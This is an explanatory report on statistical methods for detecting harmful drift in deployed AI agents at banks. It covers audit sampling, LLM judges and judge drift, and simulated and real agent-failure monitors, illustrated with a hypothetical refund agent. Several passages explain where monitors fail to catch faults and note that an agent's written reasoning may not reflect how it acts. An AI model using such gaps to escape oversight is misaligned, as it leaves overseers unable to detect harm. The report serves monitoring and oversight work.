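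The test compares two bounds. One is an upper confidence bound U on the reference risk, which the firm calculates once from labelled cases. The other is a lower bound Lₜ on the average risk so far, which it updates as labels arrive. The alarm comes when

Lₜ > U + ε.

The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of confidence intervals that remain valid together no matter how often the firm checks them. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities chosen for the two bounds.

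This guarantee holds for any form of drift if the cases are independent and the loss has a known maximum. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention that financial losses may not have one. The refund bank could set the maximum at the largest refund the agent is authorized to pay. It could also weight each kind of mistake differently, since the method allows weighted losses.

In the main test on real images, a classifier trained on clean handwritten digits was given distorted ones, and the alarm was set to tolerate a 10% rise in errors. Over 50 runs for each distortion, only shifting and skewing the digits consistently triggered the alarm. To a human eye this was arguably the mildest distortion, so a person judging by eye would have picked out the wrong one, which supports measuring harm directly. In a second test, with photographs and three densities of fog, only the densest fog consistently did harm.

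Image errors are common enough to measure with modest samples, but a bank's costly errors may be rare. In one simulation with 1,000 labelled reference cases, the upper bound on the risk was about 2.5 percentage points above the estimate. The model in that simulation made far more errors than the refund agent. For an error rate near 1%, the gap would be about 0.7 points, which is still most of the rise that the bank wants to detect.

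Testing the average error rate since the start of monitoring can also delay an alarm. Suppose the agent's error rate is 1% for 30 days and 2% afterwards, and the bank tolerates a rise of half a percentage point. The average passes 1.5% only after another 30 days. Until then the null hypothesis is true, so even perfect labels would not justify an alarm, and the bank would lose 36,000 euros. If the error rate rose after a year instead, the bank would have to wait another year. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case, as e-detectors do, and accepting a guarantee on the average run length. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies its own change detector to the same problem, with an expected delay that shrinks as the rise in loss grows.

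### Estimating the agent's errors without labels

If labels are missing, a firm can try to predict where its model goes wrong. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes such a method, developed at J.P. Morgan's AI research group. The method trains a second model to predict the first model's error from the details of each case. These predictions are often inaccurate, so the method uses them only to separate cases where the error is probably high from those where it is probably low.

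They calibrate the sorting on labelled cases. Among the cut-offs for which at most a fifth of flagged cases are false flags, they choose the one that finds the most real high errors. Their null hypothesis is that the average share of high-error cases has not risen by more than a tolerated amount. The statistic is a lower bound, calculated as the share of cases flagged in live use minus both the false flags expected from calibration and an allowance for chance. An alarm follows when it exceeds the upper bound from the reference period.

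The chance of a false alarm stays below the chosen level only if low-error cases that get flagged are no more common in live use than they were in calibration. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim this condition always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in their tests.

The main experiment used about 7,300 artificial shifts in four datasets, including one on home-equity credit. The method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These rates are not directly comparable, because each version was scored against its own list of harmful shifts, which were the ones it would have flagged had it known the true errors. The list had 2,971 shifts for the full method and 1,218 for the simpler version.

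Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained income classifiers on 2014 data from individual American states and applied them to other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The absence of an alarm from this kind of monitor is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

The method would also miss the refund agent's fault, because the supplier's update changed the agent, not the claims. A model that predicts errors from the claims alone would give the same predictions before and after the update, so the share of claims flagged would stay the same while wrong closures doubled. The method suits a fixed model that is given unfamiliar cases, such as the surge of flight claims after an airline fails. The bank could add the agent's action to the inputs, but the predictions of a model trained on old cases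 would then mostly track the number of closures, which the bank can count directly.

### Allowing for a tolerable change in inputs

WATCH, a 2025 method, separates input changes that a firm can tolerate from other changes. It uses weighted conformal test martingales, which let the null hypothesis adapt, as Zhou and colleagues note. For the refund bank, the null hypothesis is that the mix of claims may have changed but the agent still treats each type of claim as before.

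The ordinary martingale ranks each new case against all earlier cases, counting them equally. The weighted version multiplies each earlier case by its type's current share of cases divided by that type's share in the reference period. When flight claims rise from a tenth to a third of the total, each earlier flight claim counts 3.3 times and each other claim 0.74 times. With these weights, the expected closure rate is the 1.5% calculated earlier for this mix. The agent closes claims at that rate, so the gambler wins nothing on average. If the supplier's update then doubles closures within each type, the gambler starts to make money.

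The limit on false alarms is the same as for an ordinary conformal test martingale if the weights are right. That assumption is the one most likely to fail, because a bank can count flight claims but has to estimate how common each kind of free-text message has become. A new type of claim still has no past examples to weight.

A tolerable change in inputs can still cause harm. Suppose the agent wrongly closes 1.5% of flight claims and 0.2% of others. The airline's failure would raise wrong closures from about 7 to 13 a day, even though the agent treats each type of claim as it did before. WATCH would adapt to this shift and raise no alarm. It could also raise an alarm when the agent's decisions improve. WATCH is better suited to finding the source of a drift than to measuring the harm it causes.

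### Why labels come late in finance

The methods that measure harm most directly need labels, and financial labels arrive late. Amoukou and colleagues cite credit scoring as a case where true outcomes are not available when a firm needs them. A chargeback, in which a customer's bank reverses a disputed card payment, can come months after the purchase. Lenders commonly wait until a payment is 90 days late before treating a loan as in default.

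Suppose the refund agent normally closes 20 cases a day, 5 of them wrongly, and after the update closes 40 a day, 25 of them wrongly. Half of the affected customers complain, each 30 days later. Complaints would jump from two or three a day to 12 or 13, and the complaints department would probably notice within a day or two. But the jump would start only 30 days after the update, by which time the extra losses would have reached 36,000 euros. A better statistical test could detect the jump at most a day sooner, because nearly all the delay comes from waiting for customers to complain.

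The lender in the earlier example would wait longer. If the first instalment is due after a month, even a borrower who never pays takes four months to default. By then the agent's mistake would have added about 4 million euros in expected losses. Missed first payments would give a warning after one month, though some of those borrowers would catch up. The 50 creditworthy applicants declined each day would never generate a label, because they received no loan.

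Late labels also make recent work look better than it is. If a bank divides complaints by cases, the rate for last week's cases will look low because many complaints have not arrived yet. The bank should compare cases at the same age, for example by counting complaints within 14 days of each decision. Complaints are also a biased sample because they leave out customers who find it hard to complain, who may be the ones a wrong closure hurts most.

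### How many cases staff need to audit

Staff can produce labels early by taking a random sample of the agent's cases and deciding them again. They should decide each case before seeing the agent's answer, or they may defer to it. The sample must be random because a sample of only suspicious cases would bias the estimate of the overall error rate.

Take the simplest version of the example, in which every closure is wrong and the rate of wrong closures rises from 1% to 2%. To distinguish a rate p₀ from a higher rate p₁ with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detection, the bank needs about

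n = ((1.645 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + 1.282 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀))²

audits. Here, that is (0.343 ÷ 0.01)², or about 1,180. The expected number of wrong closures in such a sample rises from about 12 to 24, and smaller samples would leave too much overlap between the two.

The calculation assumes a single test starting on the day of the update, which the bank could not have known. A CUSUM of the audit results avoids this assumption. The table gives its average delay when the bank sets the limit for one false alarm a year, calculated with the same approximation used earlier for the calibrated CUSUM.

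| Audits a day | Single test: days, loss | CUSUM: average days, loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59 days, 71,000 euros | 30 days, 36,000 euros |
| 100 | 12 days, 14,000 euros | 10 days, 12,000 euros |
| 400 | 3 days, 3,500 euros | 3 days, 3,900 euros |

A reviewer who reads 20 cases a day, as in the first section, can therefore find the fault in about a month if somebody keeps a running total. At five minutes a case, 100 audits take one person a full day. That is a lot of time when nothing is wrong, but the bank can use those hours better by choosing which actions to audit.

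In the earlier version, where 5 of 20 closures are normally wrong and 25 of 40 are wrong after the update, the rate of wrong closures among all cases rises from 0.25% to 1.25%, and the formula gives about 500 random audits. Among closures alone, the rate rises from 25% to 62.5%. A reviewer who checks 16 random closures and raises an alarm if at least eight are wrong has a 90% chance of detecting the change and a 3% chance of a false alarm. The agent produces 16 closures in less than half a day.

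The bank still has to sample the other actions, since the next fault may affect declines or refunds. It can combine the samples into one estimate:

daily cost of errors = sum over actions of (cases × share wrong among those audited × cost of each error).

Before the update, closures contribute 20 × 25% × 60, or 300 euros a day. Afterwards they contribute 40 × 62.5% × 60, or 1,500 euros a day, so the update costs 1,200 euros a day. Unlike a distance between distributions, this figure would stay flat during the January surge if the agent kept deciding correctly.

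The weights also magnify random variation in the estimate. Suppose a wrong decline costs 90 euros and staff audit 25 of the 500 declines each day. Each error they find counts as 20, so finding one adds 1,800 euros to that day's estimate, more than the entire effect of the update. For thinly sampled actions, the bank needs to average the estimates over several weeks before acting on them.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly mark 1% of correct decisions as errors, the error rates they report in the simplest version are about 2% and 3%. Distinguishing those rates takes roughly 2,000 audits instead of 1,180. For a rare error, having a second person check each reported mistake may therefore be cheaper than auditing more cases.

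### Combining audits with an automated judge

A language model can score every case for much less than staff would cost, but it makes errors of its own. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas so that a few human labels correct many automated ones. With the simplest weighting, their estimate is

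risk = judge's error rate on unaudited cases + (staff's error rate on audited cases − judge's error rate on audited cases).

Suppose staff audit 100 cases and find two wrong decisions, while the judge marks four of the same cases as wrong. The judge appears to overstate errors by two percentage points. If it marks 3% of the other 1,900 cases as wrong, the corrected estimate is 1%.

The null hypothesis and the alarm rule are the same as in the 2021 method. The limit on false alarms holds however bad the judge is, because the correction removes its bias on average. A bad judge only adds noise, and the firm can reduce its weight. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

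1 − ρ² ÷ (1 + n ÷ N)

times what it would be with audits alone, where n is the number of audited cases, N the number of unaudited ones and ρ the correlation between the judge's verdicts and those of staff. With a correlation of 0.8 and 100 audits among 2,000 cases, this is 0.39. The bank would need about 460 audits instead of 1,180.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that answered exam-style questions. Each step provided one human-labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. From step 200 they added questions that the model could not answer, and the true risk passed its limit at step 280. Their method raised the alarm at about step 500, and a version that used only the labelled answers raised it at about step 530. In a test with images, their method raised the alarm about 160 steps after the limit was passed, compared with 200 for the labels-only version. A competing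 method that used no labels raised no alarm in the period.

The gains are modest, and the settings allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which few banks would accept. The method also averages risk over all the time since monitoring began, so a long good period delays the alarm here too. Its main advantage over label-free methods is that its guarantee does not depend on an assumption about the judge that nobody can check in live use.

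### When the judge changes

According to Zhou and colleagues, the most common way to monitor applications of language models is to measure the quality of their outputs, often with another model as the judge. Firms often treat the judge's scores as the truth, but the judge's supplier can also update it without notice. If scores fall, either the agent has got worse or the judge has become stricter.

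*Who Drifted* (Li, June 2026) separates changes in the agent from changes in the judge that scores it by using anchors, a fixed set of items that people have already scored. The current judge scores one anchor after every few live items, and an e-process tracks the gap between its scores and the human ones. A change in the agent can't affect this gap, because the anchors never change. A second e-process monitors the scores of live items for a fall in quality. If both raise an alarm, the method reports that the judge has changed, unless the anchor alarm comes more than a set number of items after the live-item alarm.

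Li tested this on chatbot responses and on summaries. Each condition had 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items, with a change after item 300. In the main setup, Li used 200 anchors and scored one anchor for every five live items. One change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, which raised most scores slightly. The other kept the same judge but gave it stricter instructions. The table compares the anchor method with two alternatives that used the same anchor scores. In each cell, the first figure is for responses and the second is for summaries.

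| Method | False alarms without drift | New judge model detected | Stricter instructions detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor e-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley test | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |

The rolling z-test, which Li calls the industry default, compares recent scores with a baseline at the 5% level after every observation. It raised false alarms on most streams because, like the refund bank's nightly 5% test, it did not correct for repeated testing. A z-test with a limit calibrated for repeated use would do better. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM, had a calibrated limit but missed most of the small changes that the new judge model caused.

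The anchor method was slower than the z-test, taking a median of 498 items to detect the new judge model on responses and 555 on summaries. It never attributed that change to the agent, partly because the new judge was more lenient and the other monitor reacts only to falling scores. The stricter instructions were a better test of attribution. With an allowance of 300 items between the two alarms, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on responses and in every run on summaries.

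Those results depend on having enough anchors. With only 50 anchors, and one scored for every 20 live items, an artificial change in the judge led to the wrong verdict, which would have attributed the change to the agent, in 48 of 60 runs on responses and 58 of 60 on summaries. The method also missed real falls in quality in about a third of runs on responses and a few on summaries. None of the data came from finance, and Li warns that anchors become outdated when the standard for a good answer changes. If the refund bank's compliance team rewrote the rules on closing cases, staff would have to score the anchors again.

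A firm that already audits random cases every day needs anchors less. In the method by Zhang and colleagues, new human labels correct the judge in use that day, so a change in the judge makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. Anchors take less staff time, because staff score them only once. But Sadhuka and colleagues point out that scores that match success rates on average do not guarantee a low rate of false alarms when a firm uses them to stop an agent's work.

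The refund agent and its judge might also run on the same supplier's model. One overnight update could then make the agent close too many cases and change how the judge scores them. Li's method would report a change in the judge, because it is designed to do so when both alarms go off close together. The extra closures would continue until staff audited the cases.

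## Tests in simulations and on language-model agents

The tests closest to the refund bank's problem use either simulated financial decisions or real language-model agents, but not both. In the financial simulations, formulas make the decisions, so the researchers know exactly when the behaviour changed and can measure the delay in detecting it. The real agents mostly work on research tasks and benchmarks, and the monitor usually follows a single task from start to finish. Such monitors are of limited use to the refund bank, because each wrong closure looks normal by itself and only the rate reveals the fault.

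### Drift that begins among harmless actions

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues tested M2, their indicator of how closely actions match the expected distribution, on 200 simulated runs of 300 steps, with 400 decisions in each step. Each decision fell into one of eight categories, one of which was prohibited and normally made up about 1% of decisions. Half the runs had no drift. In the others, drift began at a random point between steps 60 and 139. For the first 70 steps of drift, decisions shifted only among the seven permitted categories. The prohibited share then rose towards 35%, and the researchers counted a violation once it passed 10%.

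They compared M2 with a count of prohibited actions, using the same number of decisions for each. They set both alarm limits so that at most 5% of the unchanged runs gave a false alarm. M2 raised the alarm a median of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for the count. Both monitors separated drifted runs from unchanged ones perfectly and differed only in timing.

Most of that difference comes from how the researchers designed the drift, as they acknowledge. The agent takes no prohibited actions for 70 steps, so a count of those actions cannot detect the drift during that time. If this harmless phase had lasted 10 steps, M2 would have lost most of its lead.

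The medians also suggest that M2 was not especially fast. The count raised an alarm 12 steps before the violation, so the violation must have come at least 12 steps after the prohibited share began to rise, and at least 82 steps after the drift began. M2's alarm came 65 steps before the violation, and therefore no earlier than about 17 steps into the drift, or 6,800 decisions, which is more than three days' work for the refund agent.

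The refund agent's fault is harmful from the start. Closures double to 2% on the first morning and would never reach the 10% that counts as a violation in the simulation. M2 would not detect this fault any sooner than a count of closures would. It would help with a fault that began harmlessly, for example if the agent first asked for fewer documents and weeks later started closing cases because documents were missing. It is not known whether real agents tend to fail in that order, and researchers can't find out from a simulation that assumes it. The researchers propose comparing M2 with CUSUM tests, the population stability index and several other monitors, but their simulation included none of these.

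Another simulation by the same team is closer to slow accumulation. Its 200 credit-scoring components, like the lender's agents in the earlier example, deduct points for uncertainty about an applicant, and the deductions gradually increase over 400 steps. The gap in approval rates between applicants with short credit histories and other equally creditworthy applicants grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, yet every component still passed its check for consistent treatment.

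When the researchers added a control that restricted some components whenever the gap passed 5 points, the gap stayed at 5.2 points. However, the control was given the true gap at every step, whereas a lender would have to estimate it from incomplete records of who belongs to which group. A lender's restrictions would also take time to work.

### False declines that the totals hid

A fraud model can start declining the wrong customers while its overall figures barely change. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) simulates such a model over 500 batches of 1,000 transactions, about 4% of them fraudulent. Missing a fraud costs 1 and declining an honest customer costs 0.1, so declining a transaction has the lower expected cost when the predicted chance of fraud is above 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or 9.1%.

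After batch 300, a retraining makes the model overestimate the risk for 30% of customers because of a feature unrelated to fraud, such as where they live. The operator then readjusts the threshold to keep the overall decline rate the same, which is common practice after retraining.

The overall decline rate stayed at 12.4%, and fraud losses rose too little to stand out from normal variation. But the decline rate for honest customers rose from 11% to 25% in the affected segment and fell from 11% to 5% elsewhere. In each batch, the model declined about 41 more honest customers in that segment and about 40 fewer outside it.

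Aldridge and Krawciw monitor regret, which is the loss from acting on an estimate of costs instead of the costs that materialised:

regret = cost of the decision taken − cost of the best decision in hindsight.

For the fraud model, regret is 0.1 for each false decline, 1 for each missed fraud and zero for each correct decision. Total regret rose by 3% and never crossed its limit in the remaining 200 batches, so it was useless as an alarm here. The drift moved false declines from one group to another without adding many, and missed frauds account for most of the total.

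The ratio of regret to a covariance term worked better. For a wrong decision, the covariance term equals the gap between the predicted and actual net cost of declining. Suppose the model assigns a 10% chance of fraud to an honest customer's transaction and declines it. The predicted net cost of declining is 0.1 − 1.1 × 0.10, or −0.01, while the actual cost, which is also the regret, is 0.1. The gap is 0.11, so the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.11, or 0.91. If the model assigns a 30% chance instead, the predicted cost is −0.23, the gap is 0.33 and the ratio falls to 0.30.

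The ratio is therefore near 1 for narrow mistakes and low for confident ones. After the retraining, more of the mistakes in the affected segment were confident. The overall ratio fell from 0.769 to 0.745 and crossed its limit after 13 batches. By then the model had declined about 530 extra honest customers in that segment.

Calculating the ratio requires the correct answer for every transaction, which the simulation supplies but a bank would find difficult to get. Missed fraud leads to chargebacks weeks later, but declined transactions don't, so the bank would need complaints or audits to learn which declines were wrong. With those answers, it could also compare false declines by segment and easily see a jump from 11% to 25%, so the ratio is useful mainly when nobody knows which segment to check.

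### Limits of three, four and five standard deviations

Aldridge and Krawciw set the alarm limit a chosen number of standard deviations below the ratio's normal average. They repeated the fraud simulation 30 times for each setting. The table gives the results for windows of 20 batches. The weak drift is two-thirds as strong as the main one.

| Limit | Main drift detected | Average delay when detected | Normal windows in alarm | Weak drift detected |
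|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 18 batches | 0.43% | 83% |
| 4 | 100% | 35 batches | 0% | 43% |
| 5 | 80% | 83 batches | 0% | 13% |

Raising the limit from 3 to 4 doubles the delay in detecting the main drift and halves the chance of detecting the weak one. A limit of 5 misses a fifth of the main drifts, and its average delay of 83 batches is an underestimate because it excludes runs with no alarm. As in CUSUM theory, reducing false alarms harms detection most when the drift is small.

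The false alarm rates are based on little data. The researchers set aside 100 normal batches in each of 30 runs, which gives 3,000 windows, so a rate of 0.43% means 13 windows. Neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 batches, so those 13 could belong to a single false alarm or to several. Because of this overlap, the 3,000 windows contain about as much independent information as 150 separate ones, which makes the zero rates weaker evidence than they look.

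The researchers chose a limit of 3 for fraud, where undetected drift could mean illegal discrimination. They chose 4 for trading, where they expect a false alarm to lead only to a costly review.

In a trading simulation, an agent places smaller orders when trading costs rise, and an unnoticed change makes it six times as sensitive to those costs. Regret is the loss from forcing the agent to act on the average cost instead of the actual one, so it measures how strongly orders depend on costs. The change raised regret from 0.10 to 0.53, though it need not have reduced the agent's profits.

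The researchers estimated regret first from the recorded costs and orders alone, and then by rerunning each decision with different costs while keeping all other inputs the same, which removes the variation those inputs cause. With a limit of 4, they detected the drift after an average of 5.5 periods by rerunning decisions and 16.3 periods using the records alone. Raising the limit from 3 to 5 lengthened the delay for rerun decisions from 4.3 to 8.3 periods and cut the share of normal windows in alarm from 2.3% to 0.3%.

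The threefold gain supports the earlier suggestion that the refund bank should replay fixed cases, because a replay also removes variation unrelated to the agent. The regret formula may not carry over to an agent following written instructions, because it assumes that each decision minimises a stated cost, and such an agent doesn't obviously do that.

### The same drift under two limits

A sensible statistic fails if the firm calculates its limit from the wrong comparison. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) demonstrates this in a simulation of 17 agents at a financial institution, seven of which drift. The paper's design converts the reasoning that an agent writes before each action into an embedding. It then measures the distance between the average embedding from an approved period and the average from the latest 100 tasks. An agent goes to human review if this distance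 exceeds the limit and is taken offline if it exceeds 1.5 times the limit.

The limit should reflect how much distance chance alone produces. A common shortcut is to split the approved sample into halves and measure the distance between them. But the noise depends on the sizes of the samples, roughly in proportion to

1 ÷ (size of reference sample) + 1 ÷ (size of current sample),

so the halves must produce as much noise as the samples in actual use.

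For the lowest-risk agents, the approved sample contained only 50 tasks. The shortcut compared halves of 25 tasks, which gives a noise of 0.08 on this scale, while the real comparison of 50 tasks with 100 gives 0.03. This produced a limit of about 0.126 instead of about 0.052. With the higher limit, one drifting agent only went to human review, which could leave it running for up to 14 days. With the correct limit, it went offline immediately.

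The shortcut had the opposite effect on the highest-risk agents, which had 500 approved tasks each, and made their limit too tight. Comparing two halves of 250 tasks gives a noise of 0.008, but comparing 500 tasks with 100 gives 0.012. The limit therefore flagged unchanged agents about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

The refund bank could easily make this mistake. It compares each day's 2,000 cases with a reference set of 60,000. If it set its limit by splitting the reference set into halves of 30,000, it would underestimate the noise almost eightfold, and false alarms would be routine. Narayanan and Nagaraj avoid this by drawing random samples of the sizes that the monitor will compare.

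False alarms are also more disruptive in this design, because taking one agent offline blocks every agent that depends on its output. In the simulation, the failure of one trading agent stopped six others.

With the corrected limits, all seven drifting agents went offline and the ten unchanged ones kept running. This confirms the calibration method but gives little evidence of how well the monitor would detect real drift, because the simulation used random vectors as embeddings and a single random seed, and the drift was large, at 3.3 to 8.3 times the limit.

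A monitor that reads reasoning text could also miss the refund agent's fault altogether. If the agent's closures rose from 20 to 40 a day, it might still explain them with the same sentence about missing information. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe how it reached its output.

### Monitoring one task at a time

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) gives the most detailed results for real language-model agents. At each step of a task, a small network predicts three aspects of the next step: its text, how certain the model is of its words, and details of the action such as the tool and the response time. The surprise is the prediction error compared with the usual error. A separate CUSUM accumulates the surprise for each aspect, and an alarm is raised when any of them crosses the limit. Averaging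 the aspects instead could dilute a change that affects only one.

The monitor learns only from successful runs, and Dubey aimed to set its limit so that 5% of them would exceed it. The tests covered 2,823 runs with three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to the paper's introduction, 770 of these runs used live agents with real tools, but a later passage says all 2,823 did. Dubey planted most of the faults and so knew the step at which each of those began.

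Detection depended heavily on the kind of fault. Across nine sets of runs, the monitor detected 48% to 100% of loops in which the agent repeated itself, 17% to 100% of chains of tool errors, and at most 20% of cases in which the agent received the wrong document. In the example runs that Dubey plots, the alarm came one step after each planted fault began.

Simple rules did better than the statistical monitor on the same runs. The monitor detected 54% of failures and flagged 17% of successful runs. One rule recalculated the agent's stated total from its tool results. It detected 60% of failures and flagged none of 63 successful runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised detection to 96%. These rules suit tasks with a total to recalculate and a known list of required calls. The refund bank could use a similar rule if its policy requires the agent to open a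 customer's documents before closing a case.

Early detection also made repair possible. Dubey restarted each flagged run from the last step where the agent had gathered facts. This recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again. Restarting would do little for the refund bank if the updated model closed the same case again.

The limits did not carry over from one model to another. Dubey calibrated the monitor on one open model and applied it to another developer's open model doing the same tasks. It flagged 75% of successful runs and was no better than chance at ranking failures above successes. Recalibrating it on the new model restored most of its accuracy. A supplier's update is usually a smaller change than a switch of developers, but the refund bank should expect some of the same effect. After an update, it could not rely on the alarms until it had new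 runs that staff had confirmed as successful.

The monitor also had disappointing results on data from a separate project, which consisted of 1,882 recorded runs, 771 of them failures. It ranked failed runs above successful ones fairly well, but at the threshold meant to flag 5% of successful runs, it detected only 4.8% of failures, about what random flagging would achieve. 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the fault, which left too little time for evidence to accumulate. The monitor detected about half of the 53 failures with at least nine steps remaining after the fault.

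Failures that had not been planted were also hard to detect. The monitor caught one of three cases in which an agent had invented information, and it flagged 36% of successful runs in that part of the study. Three cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the result suggests that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

### Counting the alarms from single tasks

If the refund bank ran a monitor with Dubey's detection rate of 54% and false-alarm rate of 17% on every case, it would flag about 11 of the 20 extra wrong closures each day, along with about 337 of the other 1,980 cases. Staff would have to read about 348 cases to find those 11 wrong closures. If they instead checked 20 of the day's 40 closures at random, they would find about 10.

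The bank could instead track the number of flags each day. In this calculation, the update causes errors in 20 cases a day that would otherwise have been sound, and raises each one's chance of being flagged from 17% to 54%. The expected number of flags rises from 340 to about 347 a day, but the actual count varies by about 17 in either direction by chance alone.

A CUSUM of the flags would gain about 0.00005 nats per case, as little as a CUSUM of closures gains when the closure rate rises from 1% to 1.1%. Even with a calibrated limit, detection would take about four weeks, and the bank would owe about 34,000 euros in redress. Counting closures directly takes less than a day and costs the bank about 1,000 euros.

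The example favors the closure count because the bank already knows which action to count. If the update made the agent's decisions wrong without changing how many cases ended in each action, the closure count would not reveal the problem, but the flags might. For known harmful actions, though, a monitor of single tasks is a poor substitute for a count. It is more useful for stopping an individual task before it does damage, if the firm can tolerate the interruptions.

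A supplier's update might also change the flags for reasons unrelated to harm. If the share of sound cases with a flag jumped from 17% to about the 75% in Dubey's test, the bank would notice within an hour. The jump would be a useful sign that the model had changed, but the bank couldn't tell from it whether the change was harmful.

### Learning what has changed in a stream of texts

Monitoring by betting, the method of Zhou and colleagues, follows a stream of outputs and so can detect a slow change in a rate. The monitor learns which feature of the texts has changed and scores each new text for it. The return on the bet is

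r = score of the new text − average score in the calibration set,

and the accumulated evidence M follows the Shiryaev–Roberts pattern, with a betting return in place of the likelihood ratio:

Mₙ = (1 + Mₙ₋₁) × (1 + λ × rₙ),

where λ is the stake.

The researchers tested this on three real streams of text or images, including data from an AI tool that writes clinical notes. Monitors that kept learning detected changes faster than fixed ones at the same false alarm level. When only a few nameable features had changed, the fastest version used a language model to generate possible features in plain words. This version also showed staff what had changed, which a distance between embeddings does not.

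Suppose the refund bank monitors its agent's letters and the language model suggests the feature "gives no decision". A letter scores 1 if it has the feature and 0 otherwise, and the stake is one half. After the update, 2% of letters have the feature, compared with 1% in a large calibration set. The evidence then grows by about 0.0031 per letter, four-fifths of the rate for a CUSUM tuned to this doubling. The rough formula gives a delay of 2.2 days instead of 1.7, plus the time it takes to find the feature.

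This monitor would not work with a small calibration set. A set of 30 letters, which was enough in the researchers' experiments, would probably include none without a decision. The average score would then be zero, so no letter could lose the bet. The normal 1% of closures would push the evidence to a limit of 730,000 in under two days, even if the agent never changed.

### False alarm rates on a common scale

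These studies measure false alarms per run, per window, per task or per observation, so their percentages cannot be compared directly. The table converts them to a common basis, the refund agent's 2,000 cases a day. The conversion assumes that one decision, transaction or task in a study corresponds to one refund case, and that windows in Narayanan and Nagaraj's study do not overlap. The table also includes E-valuator, Sadhuka and colleagues' method for limiting how often a monitor stops a task that would have succeeded.

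| Study | False alarm rate as measured | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues | At most 5% of unchanged runs, each with 120,000 decisions | At most one every 3.3 years |
| Aldridge and Krawciw, fraud, limit of 3 | 0.43% of overlapping windows | Between one every four months and one every four years |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj, highest-risk agents | 5% of windows of 100 tasks | One a day |
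| Dubey | 17% of successful tasks | About 340 a day |
| Sadhuka and colleagues | At most 5% of successful tasks | Up to 100 a day |
| Zhou and colleagues | Average run length chosen by the user | As the bank chooses |

A 5% false-positive rate can therefore mean one false alarm in three years or a hundred in a day. A bank learns very little from a supplier's claim of "5% false positives" unless the supplier says what the 5% is a percentage of. This also makes detection rates hard to compare, because any of these monitors would detect more if it were set to raise a hundred alarms a day.

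Across the studies, calibration mattered at least as much as the choice of statistic. Monitors with unsuitable alarm limits flagged 90% of unchanged agents in one study and 75% of successful runs in another. Weak or brief changes were hard to detect in every study that tested them.

Different monitors also missed different faults. Dubey compared the surprise monitor with a language-model judge, which detected every case in which the agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of those with corrupted information. The surprise monitor detected every case with corrupted information in that set but did worse on goal drift. This supports running more than one monitor, although each added monitor produces its own false alarms.

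### From constructed drift to a bank

In most of these tests, the researchers decided what would change, by how much and when. They generally chose large changes because small ones would require very long simulations or expensive runs. Aldridge and Krawciw used a single abrupt change and note that they did not test gradual or intermittent drift. A refund agent that learns from its own past closures would drift gradually. Claimants who share a successful wording would adapt when the bank responded, but none of these tests includes an opponent who changes tactics after an alarm.

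The simulated decisions are also simpler than a bank's, with no weekday effects, airline bankruptcies or batches of claims about one merchant. Narayanan and Nagaraj warn that their method of setting limits can be too optimistic when observations depend on each other. The false alarm rates in the table are therefore probably lower than a bank would get with the same settings.

The tests on real agents use realistically messy data, but their tasks are not a bank's, and the models are much weaker than those a bank could buy in late 2026. Weaker models probably loop and mishandle tool errors more often, and the monitor was best at detecting such crude failures. Drift is harder to detect in a stronger model that closes a difficult case politely and in the correct format.

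The refund bank can run a more relevant test on its own records. It would take a year of logs, choose a date at random, and relabel 20 escalations a day as closures from that date on. It would then run the monitor and record when it raised an alarm. Repeating this a thousand times with different dates would give a distribution of delays. Running the monitor on the unaltered year would show how often real weekends, seasons and batches cause alarms. The bank could also relabel only two cases a day, or start with two and add one each week.

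The test requires little beyond an analyst's time and puts no customers at risk. Because the fault is invented, the test cannot show how the agent will actually fail. But the bank would learn how many customers the agent would harm before the alarm if that kind of fault occurred.

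## Evidence from systems in use

A bank needs records of unplanned failures to learn how an agent might fail in practice. Some of the most detailed come from a stockbroker's order software and from general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) in England. Neither case involved an AI agent, but in both, harm built up from actions that looked ordinary individually.

### Results from financial firms

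Researchers at Barclays, Santander and J.P. Morgan have published monitoring methods, but the tests described earlier used simulated or public data, not agents at work in those banks. The Financial Stability Board drew the case studies in its consultation paper from firms' use of AI. It meant them to illustrate good practice and asked for more, particularly from firms other than banks.

The figures on card fraud rules and fraud losses from the bank with the fraud detection agent suggest that the agent is useful. They don't include a detection rate, a detection delay or a false alarm rate, so they don't help in judging how soon the bank would notice if the agent got worse.

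An outsider judging a monitor in use would need to know how many harmful changes occurred, how many the monitor detected and how late, and how many alarms were false. The number of harmful changes is the hardest to get, because a firm learns about the ones its monitor missed only through audits or complaints. A bank that truthfully reports that all of last year's alarms were real may have set its alarm threshold so high that only huge changes crossed it.

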